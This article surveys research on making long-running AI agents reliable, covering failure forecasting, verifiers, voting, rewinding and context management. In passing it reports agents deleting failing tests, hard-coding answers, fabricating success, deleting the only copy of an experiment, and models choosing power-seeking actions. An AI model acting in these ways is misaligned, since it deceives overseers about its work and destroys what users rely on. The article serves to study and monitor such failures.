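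The method estimates this probability, p, for each prompt in a test sample and tracks how the highest values grow as the sample gets larger. When plotted as −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the number of prompts, the highest values tend to follow a straight line, which can be extended to forecast the highest values for a much larger number of prompts.

Suppose the riskiest of 10 prompts has a 10⁻⁹ chance of producing a harmful answer, the riskiest of 100 has a 10⁻⁶ chance, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. Each tenfold increase in prompts divides the exponent by 1.5. If this continues, the riskiest of a million prompts will have an exponent of about −1.2, or about a 6% chance of producing a harmful answer. Trying each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers.

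In experiments, forecasts of a model's behaviours worked for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as in the test. These behaviours included helping with dangerous chemistry and choosing actions that would gain the model power.

The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same population as the prompts in use. This is a serious problem for long tasks, because short runs contain no situations from late in a long one. Whether a whole run fails also depends on many actions and on how the environment responds, so no single probability describes it. A tester could instead save situations from late in long runs and estimate the chance of one specific bad action in each, such as paying a supplier who isn't on the approved list. This would miss kinds of failure that nobody thought to look for.

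### Do test results carry over to real work?

Real assignments often lack the clear instructions and automatic score that test tasks usually have. OpenAI's researchers delegate work to agents, and the table shows how often the agents finished a task without anyone stepping in. The figures are from the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

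| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks changed over the seven months, so agents may have improved a great deal, researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, or both. The results also differ widely between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

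The writer Ramez Naam thinks such figures discredit the best-known charts of AI progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds that estimates based on METR's scale are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models in September, the METR-based estimate was 26.7 hours and OpenAI's was about 12 minutes, a 133-fold gap. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks that a program can score. METR's own November tests give this some support. Its staff found the evaluation designs useless, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

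The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of the 80% horizon. Treating the two groups of tasks in October as three and six hours long, and fitting METR's kind of curve to them, gives an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes, not far from Naam's figure, but a 50% horizon of about 2.4 hours. The best public models have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's harder tasks, so the gap at 50% is about elevenfold. Naam's benchmark horizons are also estimates converted from ECI, a general index of benchmark scores, rather than METR's direct measurements.

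The main reply to Naam is that the two sets of tasks differ, and that people select them differently. METR's tasks have known solutions, whereas a researcher may unknowingly delegate an impossible task. Impossible tasks shorten the horizon most at high success rates. Suppose an agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's roughly was. If 15% of its tasks become impossible, the 80% horizon shrinks fourfold, while the 50% horizon shrinks by only 30%. If 20% are impossible, the agent cannot reach 80% at any length. However, about 45% of tasks would have to be impossible to explain a tenfold gap in the 50% horizon, which seems like a lot.

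The time estimates may differ too, since METR times newcomers. The same task would probably count as shorter on OpenAI's scale if OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code. OpenAI's figures also have weaknesses. OpenAI explained in its September edition that an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and that the results left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. Some of those agents might have finished without help, but a figure for unassisted success would not count them.

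Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is a poor estimate of how long a company can leave an agent alone with the company's work. But the figures do not show that METR's measurements are wrong for the tasks METR uses. To predict how its agent will perform, a company should test it on a random sample of past assignments, including vague ones and those that people gave up on.

### Watching for silent failures in use

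No test covers everything an agent will meet, so some failures will appear only in use. A company that checks only finished jobs will not notice a problem until the whole run has failed. Mittal therefore recommends checking individual steps wherever that takes little effort. In 21% of Mittal's runs, the model at least once wrote something that the software could not read as a valid action, and this became more common as tasks got longer. Software can count these errors automatically, which makes them a useful early warning.

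For the ledger agent, a program could check after every invoice that the balance equals the sum of the lines and that no invoice number appears twice. These checks will miss a misread amount, because the balance will still equal the sum of the lines. To find such errors, somebody has to compare the ledger with the original invoices. If the agent silently misreads 1% of invoices and a person rechecks a random 5%, the agent will have processed an average of 2,000 invoices before the person finds the first mistake. By then the ledger will contain about 20 mistakes.

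Rechecking only the invoices that the agent is unsure about would take less work, but this works only if the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. The Princeton researchers found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures has not improved consistently and has sometimes got worse.

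Checking steps one at a time can also miss harm that builds up gradually. Wang and colleagues describe email agents that kept saving large attachments until the mail server stopped working, although each action was reasonable by itself. A monitor should therefore also track running totals, such as storage used, money spent and messages sent.

An agent can also get worse between jobs without anyone at the company changing it, for example when a supplier updates the model behind it. The Princeton researchers recommend repeating tests at regular intervals to catch this. The company could rerun its 200-invoice test every month and whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the scaffold.

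## What makes agents reliable over longer sequences?

Suppose the ledger agent misreads one invoice in a hundred. Its developer can lower that rate, catch misreadings before later work builds on them, or keep old material from affecting the next step. Training on longer tasks, expert corrections and written reasoning, all described earlier, mainly lower the error rate. Some errors will still occur in a long enough task, so the developer also needs a way to catch them.

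### Voting on every step

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe MAKER, a system that completed Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The puzzle took 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made no mistakes. The underlying model was GPT-4.1 mini, which is small and does not reason at length before it answers. MAKER works as follows:

1. Each call to the model makes a single move. The model sees the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the new position. It never sees the rest of the history.
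2. The software asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other. For the full run, k was 3.
3. The software discards any answer that is too long (over 750 tokens) or in the wrong format, and asks again.

To see how much voting helps, suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that votes are independent, and that all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. It has j wrong votes and j + k right ones, so its probability is pʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʲ. If every vote in it were reversed, the wrong answer would win, and the probability would be pʲ(1 − p)ʲ⁺ᵏ. Reversing the votes therefore multiplies the probability by ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ, whatever j is. The total chance of a wrong win must be smaller than the total chance of a right win by the same factor. Since one answer eventually wins,

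P(wrong answer wins) = (1 − p)ᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The table shows the result for p = 0.99.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Average votes per move | Chance of completing 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.0 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

Raising the required lead, k, from 3 to 4 takes a third more votes but makes errors 99 times less common, so k needs to grow only with the logarithm of the task's length. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was closer to one in a thousand, and at that rate k = 3 gives a 99.9% chance of finishing the task.

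Voting works best on single moves because longer answers rarely match. If each move has a 99% chance of being right, a call that made 1,000 moves would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, so agreement would take a very long time.

Discarding suspect answers mattered because some errors were not independent. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong. These were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they clustered on particular moves. When the experimenters counted overlong answers and repaired badly formatted ones instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce. Even with suspect answers discarded, one move took 18 rounds to settle.

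### Where voting fails

Voting helps only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. Suppose the ledger agent misreads one supplier's layout 60% of the time, always in the same way. A single reading is right 40% of the time, but the right amount wins the vote only 23% of the time with k = 3 and less than 2% of the time with k = 10.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found this problem in Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which two colours of checkers swap sides. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few moves of the larger puzzles it was wrong more than half the time. The paper's method first has the model choose the move several times and accepts it if all the answers agree. If they differ, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and a vote among the plans decides the move. The table shows how often o4-mini completed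 the puzzle.

| Checkers of each colour | One call per move | With voting (k = 3) | With planning ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Planning ahead can expose a move that leads to trouble later, but a mistake shared by all the first answers still gets through. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models had trouble with largely different moves, so a vote among several models might do even better. Models may not differ this much on other tasks. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B on individual mathematics problems, so the two models mostly failed on the same ones.

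MAKER also needs a short, complete description of everything that matters for the next step. In Tower of Hanoi, the positions of the disks are enough, but spotting a duplicate invoice requires a list of all the earlier ones. The answers must also be comparable. Three correct repairs to a program may have almost no lines in common, so the software can't simply count matching answers. Finally, the vote has to come before the action, because some actions, such as paying a supplier, can't be repeated to compare the results.

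Finally, Meyerson and colleagues gave the model a correct strategy. A model that must split up the task itself can do so wrongly. In an example from *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a small model had to find the paternal grandmother of a Scottish earl. It first sent a helper to find the earl's mother instead of his father. The helper returned the correct answer, so a check of its work would not have caught the mistake. Meyerson and colleagues have also tried having models vote on how to split a task, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

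### The cost of a faulty verifier

A verifier, which may be a program, a model or a person, accepts or rejects an answer without comparing it with others. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) calculates how many attempts an agent needs when a perfect verifier checks every step. If the agent errs on a share ε of its attempts and can retry without limit, it completes n steps correctly after an average of n/(1 − ε) attempts. With a 10% error rate, 1,000 steps take about 1,111 attempts.

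Real verifiers accept some wrong answers. Suppose an attempt is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability f. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

ap / (ap + f(1 − p)).

Iyengar proves that more attempts can't raise a step's success rate above this ceiling. The table applies the ceiling to a chain of 100 steps, with p = 0.9 and a = 0.95. Without a verifier, the chain would succeed about three times in 100,000.

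| Wrong answers the verifier accepts (f) | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | Chance that 100 accepted steps are all right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 56% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 89% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% |

A verifier that catches 80% of errors is therefore a big improvement, but still leaves the chain failing nine times in ten.

The same verifier also becomes less trustworthy on harder steps. If the agent reads a badly blurred invoice correctly only 1% of the time, 84% of the readings that pass the verifier with f = 5% are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) similarly concludes that the more attempts an agent needs before a verifier accepts an answer, the more likely that answer is to be wrong, so after several rejections, asking a person is safer than trying again.

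Adding more judges may not help, because judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote lowers the ceiling if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. This happened on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

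### Can agents check their own work?

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten models on tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a computer. They rebuilt the computer's state at the moment each agent first had a complete solution and ran the official test on it, so that they could compare the result with the agent's own check.

The agents checked their solutions more than 99% of the time, but caught only 61% of the wrong ones. When an agent found no problem, its solution was right only 52% of the time. Agents repaired about half the errors they found. Even so, their success rate rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one.

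Luo, Wei and colleagues then had a stronger model take over after a weaker one's first complete solution to check and fix the work. Training the weaker models on these continuations raised their success by 10 to 17 points. Training them on the stronger model's complete runs helped less, by 4 to 9 points, probably because those runs contained the stronger model's mistakes rather than the weaker models' own. DAgger relies on the same idea, training the learner on an expert's choice of action in states the learner itself reached.

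Agents may fail partly because they check their work too late. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) reports that agents did most of their checking just before they stopped, when little room remained for corrections. Every successful run in that study included checking, but this does not prove that checking caused the success, since an agent that gets stuck may never have anything to check.

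*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in software, computer use and science. In runs where agents made a mistake, they completed the task only 30.5% of the time and never noticed the mistake 38.5% of the time. Other models were also poor at finding mistakes. The best of six leading models located the first mistake in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs.

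Rahman and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Scout, to find mistakes and used it to choose the best of several complete runs.

| Benchmark | One run | Best of several runs, chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench (repairing software) | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (analysing biological data) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

This approach multiplies the cost, and it works only where the agent can practise on copies. It can also miss harm that the final test doesn't measure. In one run that counted as a success, an agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment.

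### Going back to an earlier state

An agent that finds an error also needs a way to undo its effects. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves the agent's record and its files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent thinks it is stuck, it can choose an earlier point and write a note about what went wrong. The system restores the record and files from that point, adds the note to the record, and lets the agent continue.

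They tested this on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After every submission, a program told the agent the first requirement it had not met. In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and list a collection of image files, including six that were deliberately broken, without changing them. In all three approaches, the agents had trouble with the broken files:

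- An agent that could only continue overwrote the six files and never managed to recreate them exactly.
- An agent that restarted from scratch got the files back but lost its repairs each time, and failed 26 attempts.
- An agent that could rewind returned to the moment before the overwriting, kept its repairs and finished the task.

Across all the tasks, rewinding raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 failed runs and continued each from the same point, both with and without the ability to rewind. Agents rescued 30% of these runs when they could rewind and 8% when they could only continue.

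Removing any part of the system did serious harm.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Rewinding the record and files, with a note | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the record | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rewinding. If the system restores only the record, the agent works from a description that no longer matches the files. Without a note, the agent may repeat the same mistake.

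The gain was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. Restarting from scratch reduced it to 70.8%. MettleBench probably favours rewinding because many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo. MettleBench also gives detailed feedback, so the agent learns of problems that a real employer may not notice for weeks.

Work by Wang, Wen and colleagues suggests that restoring an agent to an earlier state often isn't enough by itself. They had a language model trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs, nearly all of them by teams of agents answering questions. The model judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In another 56, it judged that the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have done the same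 thing again.

In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed, but agents did not act on it in 88% of those cases. Someone or something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. This makes responses look less effective than they are, because a study of failed runs excludes those that a good response saved.

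Restoring a saved copy cannot undo an email or a bank transfer. Zhuang and colleagues' system restores only files in the agent's workspace, and Wang, Wen and colleagues warn that a restored agent may send a payment again. Ordinary software prevents this by giving each request an identifier, so that the bank can recognise a repeat. But a language model writes its request afresh each time, and a slightly different request may get a different identifier. The software around the ledger agent should therefore create the identifier from the invoice, and check whether the payment has gone through before trying again.

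### Carrying less from one step to the next

The simplest way to keep old material out of an agent's context is to start a fresh one for each subtask. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) describes the trade-off in giving a subtask to a helper agent with its own context. The helper's searches and failed attempts stay out of the main agent's context, but the main agent has to tell the helper everything it needs to know. These briefings can go wrong. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) examined 1,642 recorded runs by teams of agents and found some misalignment between the agents in 53.3% of them, though not all of those runs necessarily failed as a result.

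Context folding has the agent summarize its own work. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the agent opens a branch for a subtask, such as finding where a program reads its settings, and works there with a copy of its current record. When it finishes, it writes a short summary, and the software removes everything else in the branch from the record.

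They compared folding with two alternatives, using the same 36-billion-parameter model and training data. BrowseComp-Plus tests whether an agent can find facts that take many searches to locate, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether it can repair real software.

| Agent | Longest context, in tokens | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no extra training | 327,000 | 47.8% | 55.2% |
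| Summaries, no extra training | 32,000 | 38.6% | 48.8% |
| Folding, no extra training | 32,000 | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Full history, standard training | 327,000 | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summaries, standard training | 32,000 | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding, standard training | 32,000 | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, special training | 32,000 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Without extra training, keeping the full history worked best. After the same standard reinforcement learning, folding and keeping the full history worked about equally well, since the 2.7-point difference on BrowseComp-Plus is only four questions out of 150. So the clearest benefit of folding is that the agent does about as well with a context a tenth as long.

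The special training penalised the agent for doing bulky work outside a branch, straying from a subtask and making failed tool calls. It improved the results further, but the full-history agent received no penalty for failed tool calls, and such a penalty might have helped that agent too.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of managing the context, including summaries, deleting old search results, and folding, on three search benchmarks. All seven beat keeping the full history, raising average accuracy from 54.4% to between 59.3% and 64.9% for a large Qwen3.5 model, and from 51.8% to between 57.5% and 60.4% for GLM-4.7. Folding was the best method for Qwen3.5 and the worst for GLM-4.7.

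Much of the gain came from searching for longer. On the hardest benchmark, agents with the full history ended more than half their runs by giving up or offering a wrong answer they were unsure of, long before the context was full. Agents using the other methods made 1.7 to 2.7 times as many tool calls. Telling the agents to keep searching made almost no difference, which suggests the record of failed searches made them less likely to try again.

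Shortening the record can hurt performance in other kinds of work. Old search results are often useless once the agent has read them, but a setting it changed an hour ago may still matter. *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 40 computer-use tasks. Keeping only recent messages or writing ordinary summaries lowered the model's scores. With a more structured record, it earned more partial credit than with ordinary summaries but completed 22.5% of the tasks, the same share as with the full history.

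Agents can also learn to write better notes. *MEMENTO* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to take notes as it read whole books. Its accuracy on questions about the books rose from 36.9% to 67.8%, with at most 20,000 tokens in context at a time. That nearly matched an agent built on a model about 100 times larger, at a ninth of the cost. Rereading when it was unsure added only one percentage point and used 43% of its tokens, partly because the model was confident in most of its wrong answers. Nobody has shown that the skill carries over to work such as programming.

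For the ledger agent, good notes would include the last invoice entered, the balance, the payment rules and every invoice number entered so far. A program could keep the list of invoice numbers more reliably than a model could.

### Claims about multi-day software projects

Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, doubts the many programmers who say they have left agents to build complex software for hours or days without help. Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, argues that the agents usually failed without anyone noticing. The main examples are a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run) from experiments by the teams behind the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code. Gorman says neither program worked.

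This is weak evidence about those two projects because Gorman does not say how long the agents ran, how many there were, how much people helped or which tests the programs failed. A compiler that "didn't work" might be useless, or it might handle most programs and fail on a few.

The general warning has better support. Gorman notes that coding agents sometimes delete failing tests or hard-code the expected answers to make tests pass. Rahman and colleagues also found runs in which agents fabricated success, and *Multi-step SWE* reports that agents claimed to have completed about half of the requests they failed. Gorman recommends checking a project's tests with mutation testing, in which a program plants small faults in the code and counts how many the tests catch.

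Gorman goes too far in doubting that any technology like this will ever work reliably for long without help. MAKER made over a million moves in a row without error, though it was solving a puzzle that, unlike building a browser, has a known strategy and one right move at each step.

Run length is also a poor sign of what an agent achieved, because stuck agents keep working. On MettleBench without rewinding, Kimi K2.5 averaged 312 recorded events per task and completed 28% of tasks, while GPT-5.4 averaged about 50 events and completed 62%. A useful account of a multi-day project would therefore give, as well as its length, the number of agents, every human intervention, the known defects, and the results of tests the agents could not see or change.

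### How much comes from the model and how much from the scaffold?

Zhuang and colleagues' tests on MettleBench allow a rough comparison of the effects of model, scaffold and rewinding. Seven models using the same scaffold without rewinding completed between 28.0% and 73.2% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 completed between 58.5% and 67.1% in three different scaffolds without rewinding, and adding rewinding raised its scores by 16 to 26 points. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the choice of basic scaffold, but rewinding took GPT-5.4 from 11 points behind the best of the other models to well ahead of it. The other models might have improved with rewinding too.

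In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a better model outperformed a weaker one with a better scaffold. GPT-5 with its full history scored 79.3% on BrowseComp-Plus and 71.8% on SWE-bench Verified, while the specially trained folding agent scored 62.0% and 58.0%.

In MAKER, by contrast, voting and splitting the task account for nearly all of the gain. GPT-4.1 mini makes one error in a thousand moves, so on its own it would almost certainly fail within 10,000 moves. More expensive reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more for the same result.

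Extra computation does not help every agent. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of ten leading agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably improved success rates. The agents often could not tell which of their attempts had worked, so a better verifier might have helped them more than more attempts.
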